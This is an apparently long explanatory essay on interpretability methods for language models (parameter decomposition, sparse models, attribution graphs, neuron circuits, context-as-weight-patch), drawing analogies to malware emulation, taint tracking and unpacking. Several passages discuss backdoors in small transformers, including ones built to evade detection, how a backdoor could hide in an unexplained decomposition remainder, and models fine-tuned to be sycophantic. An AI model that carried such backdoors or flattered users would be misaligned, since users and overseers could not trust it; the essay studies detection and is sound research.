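$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix} = \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix} + \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

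The method therefore looks for subcomponents with four properties:

- They add up to the original weights. Whatever they miss goes into a remainder, which training keeps small.
- As few of them as possible matter for any given input.
- Any selection that includes the ones that matter reproduces the model's output, whichever others it also includes.
- Each one is simple. Being a single outer product helps, and training also penalises subcomponents that matter too often, since these may combine several unrelated operations.

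To enforce the third property, the researchers train a second network that estimates how important each subcomponent is at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then turn the unimportant ones down by varying amounts and compare the model's output with the original. Turning them all off together would be too easy a test. If two subcomponents add 3 and −3 to the same score, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one shifts the score by 3, so the method has to count both as important. Random combinations catch some of these cases. In the adversarial part, the method also uses gradient ascent to search for the combination that changes the output most, and trains the decomposition to withstand it.

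The search also keeps the method from reporting parts that the network doesn't have. Without the search, the method could replace one broad operation with hundreds of narrow copies, each suited to a few training examples, and mark only one of them as important at a time. But the search can leave the other copies on, and their outputs then add up and ruin the result.

The researchers applied this to a four-layer model trained on The Pile, a large collection of text. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 ever mattered and an average of only 205 mattered at any one token. With all subcomponents switched on, the model's prediction error rose from 2.71 to 2.72. With only the important ones on, it was between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original model reached after 8 to 12 percent of its training compute. The decomposition also withstands only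 a limited search for failures. Its output diverged from the original model's by 0.8 after 20 steps of gradient ascent and by 25 after 160.

For attention, the decomposition separates what the weights fix from what the prompt supplies. If $c$ runs over the subcomponents of $W_Q$ and $c'$ over those of $W_K$, a head's attention score is

$$\sum_{c,c'} (V_c \cdot x_i)\,\left(U_c^\top R_\tau\, U_{c'}\right)\,(V_{c'} \cdot x_j)$$

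where $R_\tau$ is a rotation that depends only on the distance $\tau$ between the two tokens. The middle factor, after some rescaling, is the static interaction strength of the pair, and it is the same for every prompt. Multiplying the middle factor by the outer two gives the data-dependent interaction strength, which varies with the tokens. One query subcomponent, for example, responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs, and one key subcomponent responds to "it". The weights fix how strongly the two interact at each distance, but only the prompt determines whether "it" and "is" occur.

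The researchers used the static strengths to predict what one pair of subcomponents does, then tested the prediction. The pair interacted most strongly at short distances, in several heads, which suggested that it makes each token attend to the tokens just before it. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing any other in that layer had little effect. As a proof of concept, they also rewrote by hand the part of the model's computation involved in predicting emotions.

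The main alternative is the transcoder, a separate network trained to imitate an MLP layer with only a few units active at a time. When each method used its usual training objective, the decomposition lost less accuracy for the same number of active parts, under three ways of counting them. This advantage disappeared when the researchers matched the objectives, although the transcoders overfitted to theirs and the decomposition did not. The methods differed more clearly when the researchers varied how many parts they allowed. The decomposition used between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents whether they gave it half the original number or four times as many. Transcoders used nearly all the extra units, whether they had 4,000 or 32,000. If the parts are in the model, their number shouldn't depend on how many the analyst allows, so this is good evidence for the decomposition, at least at this size.

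### Models trained to be readable

Another approach is to train models whose weights are easier to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, forced most of the weights to be zero during training, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. They trained the models on Python code and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same pretraining loss.

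In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects an opening mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value, so the last token attends to the opening mark and copies its type. Only 41 connections link these components to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Like the induction head, the circuit is a fixed rule for using something the prompt supplies.

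A second circuit determines whether a list is closed with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head applies a threshold to the average. The researchers inferred that a long list would dilute the average and make the model leave out the second bracket. The model made this error, as did dense models of similar ability. This is the best evidence for the view so far, because the researchers used a description of the weights to correctly predict an error on prompts unlike those used to find the circuit.

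Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to explain weight-sparse models one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short Python function that picks out those places. Such a function describes when a weight matters, but not what it does. The explanation passed if restoring the weight only in those places undid at least 75 percent of the effect and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25 percent. On fresh text, 15.0 percent of the nonzero weights they sampled from Gao and colleagues' model passed reliably. In another sparse model the figure was 9.6 percent, compared with 1.5 percent in its dense counterpart and 0.4 percent in Pythia-70m, an ordinary pretrained model. Sparse training helps, but even in the best case about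 85 percent of the nonzero weights have no reliable short explanation.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, cite a figure of 100 to 1,000 times as much compute for interpretable sparse models as for dense models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues could not get beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping their sparse models interpretable, and they doubt that such models will ever match the best dense ones. They have preliminary results from training a sparse model to mirror an existing dense one, which might make the dense model's circuits readable without replacing it.

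### How much of the reading depends on data

All of these accounts except the work on induction heads depended on running the model. The decomposition used text to determine which subcomponents matter, and even its static interaction strength uses the sign of each subcomponent's average activation, which comes from data. Gao and colleagues found their circuits by pruning the model on examples of each task. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* explains particular answers with attribution graphs, which trace one prompt at a time.

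Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, argue that weights alone don't determine which decomposition matches the operations a model carries out. If the activations entering the two-by-two matrix above always lie along one axis or the other, the first decomposition needs only one part at a time, while the second always needs both. If they lie along the diagonals, the reverse is true. The matrix is the same in either case, so an analyst has to look at activations to choose between the decompositions.

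Their own method uses one set of sparse units both to describe the activations and to switch parts of the weights on and off. They trained it on 2 billion tokens for each matrix and applied it to one attention matrix of Qwen-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. On a matrix from the smaller Gemma-2-2B, they asked a language model to pick out the one text example that didn't belong with a part's other examples. It succeeded 62 percent of the time for their parts and 20 percent, no better than guessing, for parts found by adversarial parameter decomposition. The earlier method's good results on a four-layer model may therefore not carry over to larger models.

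Yan and colleagues approximate each matrix by the product of two sparse matrices, and match the accuracy of transcoders using less than 1 percent as much text. One variant uses no text and treats every input direction as equally important. This avoids the objection, but the variant can waste its limited number of connections on directions the model rarely uses, which makes it less accurate on the directions that matter most.

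A more direct reply is that data may help to find the parts without making them depend on the prompt. Each $U_c$ and $V_c$ is a fixed vector once training ends. A reverse engineer who runs a program to find where its functions begin, and then reads those functions, still ends up with a description of code that also runs on other inputs. The bracket circuit shows that the same can be true of a language model.

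I find this reply convincing for operations that the data exercised, but it doesn't cover the rest. Suppose a backdoor responds to a word missing from the text used for the decomposition. The weights that implement it then don't affect any output the method uses, so no subcomponent is rated important for it, and it may end up in the remainder. The subcomponents and the remainder still add up to the original weights, so the backdoor is still there, but the analyst has only a matrix of unexplained numbers. The main attraction of reading weights was that it would cover prompts nobody has tried, and a decomposition that depends on data can't guarantee that.

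Even with a complete list of parts, an analyst would also have to run the model on an ordinary prompt, such as "hot → chaud, day → jour, big →", to learn which few parts matter at the last arrow. With an induction head, the analyst can already tell from its two tables how it will use any prompt. None of the methods above has produced a comparable rule for how a model infers a task from examples.

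The four-layer model with 67 million weights is the largest that adversarial parameter decomposition has covered in full, apart from its embeddings. Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with about 124 million parameters, but they had to fine-tune the result. In larger models, up to Qwen3.5-27B (27 billion parameters), they replaced only a single matrix.

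### Giving the weights to a language model

One way to interpret a network without running it is to give its weights to a language model as text. Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could identify what small networks had been trained to do from their raw weights. According to *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), Astra also wrote a network of 20,486 weights in a single reply, without tools, and the network scored 517 points at a version of the game Breakout. A network of the same design scored 25 after 500 million steps of training.

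Follow-up tests of the reading gave worse results. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, a researcher asked Claude Opus 5.5 to interpret image-classifying networks of about 125,000 weights. On a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, Claude correctly found that the outputs fall into two groups, vehicles and animals. When the researcher reordered the outputs, Claude found the groups in their new positions but named the classes in the usual CIFAR-10 order, and every pair it interpreted was wrong. In a network that classifies satellite photographs with 99.57 percent accuracy, it took the output for trees to be "frog". Claude's arithmetic was mostly sound, but it took the meanings of the outputs from familiar datasets. Olah's point that code is uninformative to someone who doesn't know what the variables stand for also applies to these weights.

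Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, tested reading weights separately from calculating. They trained networks to predict deaths among simulated patients. For some networks, they planted a known relationship in the data, such as a risk that climbs once a laboratory value passes a threshold. The others served as controls. Without tools, Astra recovered the planted relationship in all 12 attempts on networks of 353 weights that had one. With 3,457 weights, it still found a threshold every time, but found an interaction between two laboratory values in only one of three attempts. With a calculation tool, it found the planted relationship in all 39 attempts on networks that had one, which ranged up to 38,401 weights, and never reported one in 21 attempts on the controls. It did just as well when the tool hid the weights and returned only the network's predictions.

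Reading the weights added nothing to querying the network, which counts against the view. But these networks had 20 inputs and responded smoothly to most of them, so a program can learn their behaviour from a modest number of queries. Nobody can learn a language model's behaviour across its possible prompts this way, and only a tiny fraction of those prompts may trigger a backdoor.

Kabra and colleagues tested that case. They trained a language model to answer questions about the weights of small transformers, some of which had harmless oddities, and then gave it transformers with backdoors, which it had never encountered. The model rated a backdoored transformer as more suspicious than a clean one about 93 percent of the time, or 81 percent when the test included backdoors designed to be faint or to evade detection. At a setting that caught 94 percent of the standard backdoors, it also flagged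 20 percent of the clean transformers. The transformers had only about 2,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, so trying each token as the trigger would also have been quick. The experiment shows that backdoors leave recognisable marks in weights, but it does not yet show that reading the weights can find backdoors that running the transformer would miss.

The researchers had first trained the same language model to predict a transformer's outputs from its weights. When it had to compute a whole MLP block in one step, its accuracy plateaued at 45 percent, which it could reach without using the MLP weights. It reached 99 percent on complete transformers once the researchers had it do one matrix multiplication at a time and used ordinary code for the remaining operations. But reading the transformer this way amounted to running it slowly.

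Kundu directly compared reading and running on a behaviour that depends on the prompt. Kundu fine-tuned three pairs of copies of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, so that one model in each pair answered honestly and the other was sycophantic, repeating whatever answer the user suggested. Given all the weights and a tool for computing with them, Claude identified the sycophantic model in six of six attempts. Astra had failed in all four attempts in Takehi and colleagues' work. Claude used the OV circuits to work out which model's late attention heads copied answer labels more strongly. With only three pairs, Claude could have succeeded by luck.

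Claude also had to name the head responsible. None of the heads it chose from the weights passed Kundu's test, which required the head to attend much more to the user's suggestion in the sycophantic model than in the honest one. The test may be somewhat unfair, since Claude's claim was about what those heads copy, not where they attend. In another six attempts, Claude could also see the models' attention patterns on prompts it wrote. It again identified the right model every time, and every head it named passed.

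## The view that each run has to be recorded and traced

In Kundu's experiment, Claude named the right attention heads only once it could watch the models process prompts, as the second view would predict. When a model continues "hot → chaud, day → jour, big →" with "grand", the earlier tokens it used and the heads that carried them forward are facts about that run. The weights limit what can happen in a run but still allow very different things to happen. A record of the run contains everything that did happen, including every number the model computed.

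People who investigate misbehaving models usually want to know this kind of fact. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to decompose whole models into parts it could understand, and has now shifted much of its effort elsewhere. One reason, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is the growing need to explain particular incidents, such as cyber exploits that models directed at real systems. These investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in the context drove its decision, and a general account of how the model handles prompts wouldn't establish either.

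Someone who reads only the weights can also find connections that never matter. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that, because so many components share the residual stream's limited dimensions, two components can have a large weight between them even if they never interact on real text. A trace leaves out such connections, since it covers only interactions that took place.

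### Emulation and replay

Malware analysts often run a suspicious program in an emulator, software that imitates a processor one instruction at a time. The emulator can log every instruction and the values it reads and writes. The logging happens outside the imitated machine, where the malware can't easily interfere. But detailed logging makes the program run many times slower. Malware that checks the clock may detect the slowdown and behave differently, and a server it contacts may time out.

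Record and replay avoids this by separating the run from the analysis. The recorder saves the machine's starting state and all outside input during the run, such as keystrokes, network packets and the timing of interrupts. A processor given the same starting state and input repeats the same steps, so the analyst can replay the run later, as slowly and as often as necessary. The logs are compact enough that, according to the documentation of PANDA, an open-source record-and-replay tool, a few hundred megabytes can replay a nine-billion-instruction start-up of the FreeBSD operating system.

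Replaying a transformer's run requires an even shorter log. The run starts from the weights, and only tokens enter from outside, so the weights and the text are enough to recompute every activation and cache entry. Recording doesn't disturb the run either. The analyst can also change one value partway through and recompute the rest. With a malware replay, this works only until the program needs a response from a computer network that the log doesn't contain.

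Most chat systems pick each next token at random, in proportion to its probability, but an analyst can replay a run without reproducing the random numbers by feeding the tokens in the transcript back into the model. Tool results can be replayed the same way, even if a web page has since changed, because whatever the model read entered its context as text. The analyst therefore needs the complete transcript, including system prompts and tool results that the user may never have seen. The replay covers only the model, so it can't explain why a search engine returned one page instead of another.

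Rounding causes a subtler problem. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can matter. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, $(10^{20} - 10^{20}) + 1$ gives 1, but $10^{20} + (-10^{20} + 1)$ gives 0. The order in which a graphics processor adds numbers can depend on the size of the batch, which is the set of requests it handles together. The differences are usually tiny, but they can decide a near-tie between two tokens, and two runs of the same prompt then produce different text from that point on. The *Neuron Persona Library* documents an extreme case. It pushed each of the 442,368 neurons of Qwen3-8B up and down, one at a time, and asked the model "Who are you?". Under strong pushes, about a third of the replies changed when only the batch changed, even though the software always took the highest-scoring token.

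Feeding back the recorded tokens keeps the replayed text from diverging from the original, so the replayed activations of an ordinary run should be very close to the original ones. An analyst who needs the exact activations has to save them during the run. People outside the company that owns a closed model can save the transcript, but they can't replay the run without the weights.

### Following data through a run

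A complete record of a run doesn't explain the run by itself. In Qwen3-8B, the neurons alone produce 442 million numbers over 1,000 tokens. Traces of ordinary software are also far too long to read, so security analysts often shorten them with taint tracking, which marks chosen input data and follows everything computed from it.

Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley describe the technique in *All You Ever Wanted to Know About Dynamic Taint Analysis and Forward Symbolic Execution* (2010). The analyst decides which data to mark, how marks spread through each type of instruction, and where to check for them. For example, to catch a program that spies on its user, the analyst could mark every keystroke and check whether the program sends marked data over the network. Under the usual rule, a result is marked if any of its inputs is marked, so if `x` is marked and the program computes `y = x + 5`, then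 `y` is marked too.

This rule marks some values it shouldn't and misses others it should mark. The result of `x - x` is always zero, but the rule still marks it, which is called over-tainting. The instruction "if `x` is 1, set `y` to 1" makes `y` depend on `x` without computing it from `x`, so the rule misses the dependence.

Table lookups are especially hard to trace. A keyboard driver converts a key's code into a character by copying the entry at that position in a table. The code only determines which address is read, so an analyst who ignores addresses loses track of the keystroke. The alternative is to mark anything the program reads from an address computed from marked data. In *Pointless Tainting?* (2009), Slowinska and Bos found that this spread marks to so much unrelated data that the method was unsuitable for detecting keyloggers automatically.

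Attention works much like a table lookup in which the queries and keys determine the address and the head copies the values. But softmax never gives an entry zero weight, so marking "chaud" in the French prompt also marks every later position after a single attention layer. These marks are technically correct but useless for finding which tokens mattered.

What the analyst needs is a number for how much each token contributed. Suppose that a head at the last position attends to three earlier tokens with weights of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. These may look like shares of influence, but the head multiplies each weight by whatever it carries over from that token. If $u$ is the direction in the residual stream that raises the score of "grand", token $j$ contributes

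$$c_j = A_j \,\left(u^\top W_O W_V\, x_j\right)$$

If the bracket is 0.1 for the first token, 5 for the second and −2 for the third, the contributions are 0.09, 0.40 and −0.04, which add up to 0.45. The second token accounts for almost nine-tenths of the total with only 8 percent of the attention.

These numbers show how much each token contributed to the total, but not what the total would be without one of them. If we remove the first token, softmax redistributes its attention and the other two weights become 0.8 and 0.2. The total rises to $0.8 \times 5 - 0.2 \times 2 = 3.6$, eight times what it was. The first token made a small positive contribution, but its main effect was to draw attention away from the second. An analysis that takes the attention weights as given misses this effect.

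### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) applies graded tracing to a whole model. Its attribution graphs show which parts of the model contributed to one output token on one prompt, and by how much.

They begin by replacing the MLP layers, because they considered individual neurons too hard to interpret. The replacement is a cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary transcoder imitates one MLP layer, whereas each feature of this one reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the imitated output of that layer and all later ones:

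$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU sets a feature to zero unless its input passes a threshold, and training penalises features for being active. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active at each token. When the transcoder replaced all the MLP layers, the model predicted the same next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because the researchers left out prompts where the original model predicted the next token with very high confidence.

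A replacement that is wrong half the time can't explain a particular answer. For each prompt, the researchers therefore measure the difference between each MLP layer's real output and its imitation, and add that difference back as an error term. The corrected model reproduces every activation and the final output exactly, but only for that prompt, and it may still reach the output in a different way from the original model. The error terms appear in the graph as nodes with no inputs, and nobody can interpret them.

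The next step is to freeze the attention patterns, along with the divisors that the model uses to rescale its vectors, at the values they had in the run. Everything between one feature and the next is then linear. If feature $s$ has activation $a_s$, the edge from $s$ to a later feature $t$ is

$$E_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the direct routes from $s$ to $t$, through the residual stream and through what the frozen heads carry over. The edges coming into $t$ add up exactly to its input before the threshold. This is the calculation from the three-token example, applied to every active feature in the model.

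Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so most of them have to go. The researchers take the sizes of the edges into each node, ignoring their signs, and scale them to sum to one. If $P$ is the matrix of these proportions, the influence of each node on every other, over paths of any length, is

$$B = P + P^2 + P^3 + \dots = (I - P)^{-1} - I$$

Researchers keep only the nodes and edges that most influence the output. This usually removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by about a fifth. For one prompt about an acronym, 55 nodes remained.

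Finally, the researchers test the graph by changing features in the original model. When Claude 3.5 Haiku computed 36 + 59, the graph contained one set of paths for the rough size of the sum and another for its last digit. The researchers suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit was still right, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 in 59 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

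In broader tests, the graphs' estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of removing features. One layer after a change, the corrected model and the original responded in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew over later layers. An individual edge is therefore more trustworthy than a long chain of edges.

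Tracing a run can fail when the input is obfuscated, a weakness that would be familiar to a malware analyst. One prompt asked Haiku to write a password-stealing macro, with part of the request in scrambled letters, and Haiku refused. The researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from because almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes. The transcoder had presumably been trained on little text like this.

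The other weakness is that a graph shows only active features, just as a trace of a program contains only the instructions that ran. In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why the model made something up, an analyst has to know why a "can't answer" feature was off, but the graph omits that feature. The researchers addressed this by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about the invented Michael Batkin.

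### Why the model attended where it did

Freezing attention leaves unexplained why each head attends where it does, which is the most important step when a prompt sets up a task. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph traces this answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't explain why the model attended there. Elhage and colleagues could already explain that for toy models in 2021. The graph has the same flaw as a taint tracker that ignores addresses. The intervention tests can't reveal this gap because they also hold the attention patterns fixed. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it makes their graphs "essentially useless" on many prompts.

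The group filled much of this gap four months later. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the score that a head computes before the softmax, $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j$. They write each residual vector as a sum of features plus a bias and an error. If feature $a$ has activation $f_a$ at the attending position $i$, and feature $b$ has activation $g_b$ at position $j$, then

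$$q_i \cdot k_j = \sum_{a,b} f_a\, g_b \left(v_a^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, v_b\right) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

where $v_a$ and $v_b$ are the features' directions. Each term in the sum is the effect of one pair of features, and sorting the terms by size shows what drew the head's attention. These are called QK attributions. They do for attention what tracking addresses does for a program, but because each pair has a size, an analyst can ignore most of them.

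The researchers also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge by multiplying its attention weight by what it carries over, as in the three-token example. This is impractical in a transcoder-based graph, because the number of routes through successive heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. So they used sparse autoencoders, which re-express the residual stream as features at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer. The drawback is that edges through MLP layers are no longer linear and may describe the model only for that exact prompt.

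In the Aunt Sally prompt, the heads that fetched "Sally" combined a search for any name with a search for names of aunts and uncles. The researchers weakened the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only as these heads used them to decide where to attend. Haiku then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. These heads match concepts, unlike the toy models' induction heads, which matched identical tokens.

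A second example is close to the antonym prompt from the introduction. Haiku completes *Le contraire de "petit" est "* ("The opposite of 'small' is") with "grand". The graph had shown "small" features turning into "large" features, but not why. QK attributions showed that "opposite" features at the attending position helped direct the heads responsible. Suppressing those features made Haiku offer words close in meaning to "petit", such as "faible". Here the context sets up a task, and the trace shows where the model uses it. But this prompt names the task, which the model would have to infer from "hot → cold, day → night, big →". Kamath and colleagues list in-context learning among the subjects they still want to study.

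Their most surprising result came from a yes-or-no question about whether a banana is yellow. One set of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two fitted together, and another set did so when they didn't. The researchers had expected the model to work out a banana's colour and then compare it with the stated one, but they found no clear evidence of this. When they replaced a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the heads' queries, the answer changed from Yes to No. The same heads helped to check whether 18 + 5 = 23. In these examples, the model makes the comparison by choosing where to attend, so a graph with frozen attention would have left the comparison out.

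The method also works on behaviour that matters for safety. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a test in which Haiku answered all 129 two-option questions correctly, but only 48.1 percent of them when a statement of harmful intent came first. "Refusal" features in the queries interacted with "harm detection" features in the keys and lowered attention to the correct answer. Suppressing a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93 percent.

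QK attributions explain a head's attention scores, but softmax normalizes those scores across positions, so a head may attend to one token because another scored low. The researchers can inspect the scores at every position but have to find the important ones by hand. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, they traced Haiku's answer to "correct answer" features on "1945", but error nodes hid most of the computation that produced those features. Naming a head after what it did in one trace is also risky, because Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found in *HeadVis* that a head's behaviour across all kinds of text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests.

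### Tracing the model's own neurons

An emulator logs the malware's own instructions, whereas an attribution graph describes the features of a second network trained to imitate the one being studied. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the second network is necessary. Measuring the neurons themselves made circuits about 100 times smaller than measuring the output of the MLP layer, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed together. Many earlier comparisons that suggested neuron circuits were far too large had measured that output. A better way of estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap with sparse autoencoders.

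They tested this on sentences where the model has to choose a verb form, such as "have" after "The secretaries near the cars". To check a circuit, they set all the neurons outside it to their average values. About 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough to preserve almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb. Setting only those 200 to their averages removed almost all of that preference.

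They then asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The trace produced 257 neurons. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". The groups matched those that Anthropic's researchers had found in Haiku using transcoders. Suppressing "Texas" made the model name the capitals of other states, and changing any group except "state" changed the top answer. On most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state. Neuron circuits have no error nodes, but this method freezes attention, as the original attribution graphs did, so it doesn't show how the attention patterns were computed either.

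The agreement between the two methods may not be a coincidence. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 publicly available transcoders and found that many of their features are near-copies of single neurons. These copies account for roughly half or more of all feature activations in late layers, but there are very few in early layers. Retraining a transcoder from a different random start tended to reproduce the copies, while the other features varied more. This suggests that many of these other features reflect the transcoder's training rather than the model's structure. But transcoders pick up fine distinctions that single neurons miss. They had a feature that fired on the right phrase for 75.6 percent of 1,500 two-word phrases, while single neurons did so for almost none.

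Researchers had moved away from neurons because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, look at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and it adds "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* calls a neuron a "context-gated steering vector" because it always adds some multiple of the same vector. That vector is in the weights, but one has to run the model to find out how much of it the neuron adds.

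It is less clear how many neurons a full trace would need. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of the active experts' neurons to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) counted the neurons that 23 models needed at each token, allowing the same increase in error. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Two models close in size to Llama 3.1 8B needed about 105,000 and 170,000 neurons.

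The 200 neurons in Arora and colleagues' circuit explain only the choice between two verb forms. Preserving all of a model's predictions takes hundreds of times as many neurons at every token. Recording a full run is easy, but an analyst can follow only the part that bears on a specific question. Yona similarly looked for Photoshop's serial number check and ignored the rest of the program.

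## The view that context can be converted into a weight change and then read

A trace shows what a program did in one run. Malware analysts usually want the code as well, because it also determines what the program would do with other inputs. Tools called unpackers recover the code from packed programs. They run the program until it executes code it wrote itself, save that part of memory, and pass it to a disassembler. The analyst can then study the code without running the program again.

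On the third view, the same approach should work for a language model. After the model processes "hot → chaud, day → jour, big →", an analyst would convert what the examples set up into a weight change, discard the prompt, and read the changed weights. Researchers at Google proved in 2025 that such a change exists for almost any context. However, their proof gives a different change for each token, so the result is much less useful than a saved copy of unpacked code.

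### How unpackers save code

*PolyUnpack* (Royal, Halpin and colleagues, 2006) presented a tool that automatically extracts hidden code. The tool compares the instructions that a program executes with a static model of the code in its file. If an instruction is missing from the model, the program must have produced it while running. The paper also proved that no algorithm can always determine whether a program unpacks code, since such an algorithm would solve the halting problem.

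Renovo, a later tool, doesn't need a static model. As Roundy and Miller describe it, Renovo runs the program in an emulator, logs every write to memory, and saves any code that the program executes after writing it. Debray and colleagues used the same test, whether a program executes code it has written, to define code-modifying traces. Such tools can't determine for certain whether unpacking has finished, so they stop after a fixed time or when the program's behaviour suggests that it has. Their traces, like other detailed traces, are slow to record and cover only code that ran. Faster tools track whole pages of memory, but they can't identify which bytes on a page are code and miss code that the program later overwrites.

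A single copy of memory is enough to recover the code of a program packed with UPX. Once the unpacking stub has finished, the code no longer changes, so the copy is valid for every input. In *SoK*, Ugarte-Pedrero, Balzarotti and colleagues examined seven years of packed malware and described packers that are harder to analyze. Some restore each piece of code only just before the program needs it. Others also repack each piece after it has run, so the analyst has to make many copies and join them.

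### The context as a patch

The neural counterpart of a saved copy would be a fixed object that replaces the context. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) showed how to construct one for a single transformer block (an attention layer followed by an MLP layer). Let $a$ be the attention layer's output at the last token when that token is the only input, and let $a_C$ be its output at the same token when the context precedes it. They call the difference $\delta = a_C - a$ the context vector.

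The MLP layer begins by multiplying its input by a matrix $W$, so with the context it computes $W a_C$. To get the same result without the context, we need a patch $M$ such that

$$(W + M)\,a = W a_C, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad M a = W\delta$$

As long as $a$ is not zero, one solution is

$$M = \frac{W\delta\, a^\top}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

because $a^\top a = \lVert a \rVert^2$, which cancels the denominator and leaves $W\delta$. Everything after the first matrix then receives the same numbers as before, so the block's output is identical. The patch is a single outer product, or in other words a matrix of rank one. Other matrices would also work, but this one has the smallest sum of squared entries.

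For example, suppose that

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad a = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad a_C = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

Then $\delta = (0,1)$, $W\delta = (0,2)$ and $\lVert a \rVert^2 = 1$, which gives

$$M = \begin{pmatrix}0\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W + M = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&2\end{pmatrix}$$

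Without the context, the patched matrix turns $(1,0)$ into $(1,2)$. With the context, the original matrix turns $(1,1)$ into $(1,2)$ as well.

In a real transformer, the residual stream also carries the attention layer's output past the MLP layer. Dherin and colleagues correct for this by adding $\delta$ to the bias, a constant vector added at the end of the MLP layer, and then apply the same construction to each block in turn. They checked this numerically on a 10-layer transformer trained to do linear regression in context. Each prompt contained input-output pairs from a new linear function, followed by an input whose output the model had to predict. With the pairs removed from the prompt, the outputs of the patched model's blocks matched those of the original model's blocks, which had the pairs, to about $10^{-6}$.

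Gemma and Llama models lack the bias this construction needs. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn et al., 2025) extends the proof to them. In Gemma, the extended construction patches both matrices that receive the MLP layer's input and makes the residual correction through a trained vector that rescales the layer's output. The correction involves dividing by activations that may be close to zero, so rounding errors can become large.

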